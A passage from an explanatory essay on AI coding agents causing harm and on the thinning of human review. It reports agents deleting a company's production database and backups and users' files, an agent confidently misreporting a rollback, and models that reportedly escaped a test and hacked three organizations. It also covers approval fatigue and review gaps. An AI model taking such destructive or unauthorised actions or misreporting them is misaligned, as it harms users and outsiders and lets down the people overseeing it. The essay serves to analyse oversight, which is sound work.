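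A similar deletion in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted both the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

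Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway kept separate copies for emergencies such as a fire or a hardware failure, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway then changed the function the agent had used so that it no longer deletes data immediately.

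Both companies recovered their data, which supports the view that software mistakes are reversible. But PocketOS's customers had not chosen to use the agent, and restoring the database did not recover the 30 hours they had lost. The rescue would also be hard to repeat for many customers at once. Railway's chief executive personally told Crane the data was back, but a hosting company could not give 10,000 customers that kind of attention on the same day.

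People who use agents on their own computers may have no hosting company to restore lost files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was just experimenting with it, according to Vanlightly. Agents have also harmed outsiders during tests, including three organizations that Anthropic's models hacked, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

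Stories like these can make agents look worse than the people they replace, because an employee who deletes a folder rarely makes the news. Some of the stories are also doubtful. In October 2026 an AI agent got the blame for deleting a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup. Whether a person or an agent deleted the season, editors have to cut it again because the backup failed, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

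### Do people still check?

A person who checks an agent's work can catch a mistake before it does harm. In the example of the two agents, suppose an employee reviews each of the second agent's tasks for $10 and catches 90% of its mistakes. The remaining mistakes cost an average of $10 per task, so the agent produces a net benefit of $10 per task. If the employee gets used to clicking "approve" and catches only half of the mistakes, the rest cost an average of $50 per task, and the net benefit becomes a net loss of $30.

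Drivers paid less attention as their cars improved, and users of agents may do the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users turn off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it about 750 times do so in more than 40%.

But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks. Some interruptions also had other causes than a mistake, since in 17% of cases the user stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

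The agent sometimes stops on its own to ask the user a question, much as a Waymo car asks for remote assistance. Claude Code is more than twice as likely to ask a clarifying question on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, and it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Asking helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. Replit's agent, for example, confidently gave Lemkin a wrong answer about the rollback.

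Even a careful reviewer can run out of time. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated reviews.

| Share of changes | Before the push for AI | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
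| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate how much code now goes in without a person looking at it, because there were so many more changes than before. Reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes, so they weren't doing less work, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read those changes and found nothing that needed a comment. The AI tools may also catch faults that a tired person would miss, although a tool built on the same kind of model as the agent might miss the same faults the agent does.

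Other companies show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024.

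Comments on the other changes had fallen too, to 46% of the earlier rate. Perhaps the volume of AI-written code leaves reviewers less time for everything else, or perhaps some of the other changes also involved AI but had no record of it.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software face extra pressure because anyone can send them an unlimited number of proposed changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who work on such projects or otherwise review code. Nearly 78% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common, and respondents complained about newcomers submitting low-effort AI work. Yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, although a project would normally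 want to check strangers' work more carefully.

### Is checking code easier than watching a road?

A code reviewer has several advantages over a driver supervising a car. The reviewer sets the pace, and can start when rested, reread a difficult line, run the program or ask a colleague. A well-designed system also keeps a change from going live until the reviewer approves it, whereas a car keeps moving toward whatever is ahead if the driver does nothing.

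These advantages disappear when an agent can act before anyone checks the action. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little more time to react than a driver gets. Anthropic's data also suggests that people are less involved where more can go wrong. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

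An agent's work is also harder to check in most other professions than in programming. Anthropic, whose data comes largely from programming, notes that people can test software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. To tell whether an agent has left an important clause out of a contract, a lawyer has to understand the whole deal, which may take nearly as long as writing the contract. The results from programming are therefore probably a best case for human review.

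Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it would benefit from lighter rules. But the growth in silent approvals supports its argument, since a reviewer who must approve everything may read very little.

A company could instead ask for approval only before irreversible actions. If Anthropic's 0.8% is about right, that would be one action in 125, few enough for a person to think about each one. But someone would have to identify those actions in advance, and some are hard to recognize. For example, deleting a database can look reversible if no one realizes that the backups will be deleted too.

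Railway's remedy can work even if no one recognizes the danger beforehand. The company already held some deletions for 48 hours before making them final, and it extended that policy after the PocketOS incident. A customer now has two days to notice such a mistake instead of nine seconds. A bank could hold an agent's payments in the same way, but a delay can't help once a record has leaked, because someone may already have copied it.
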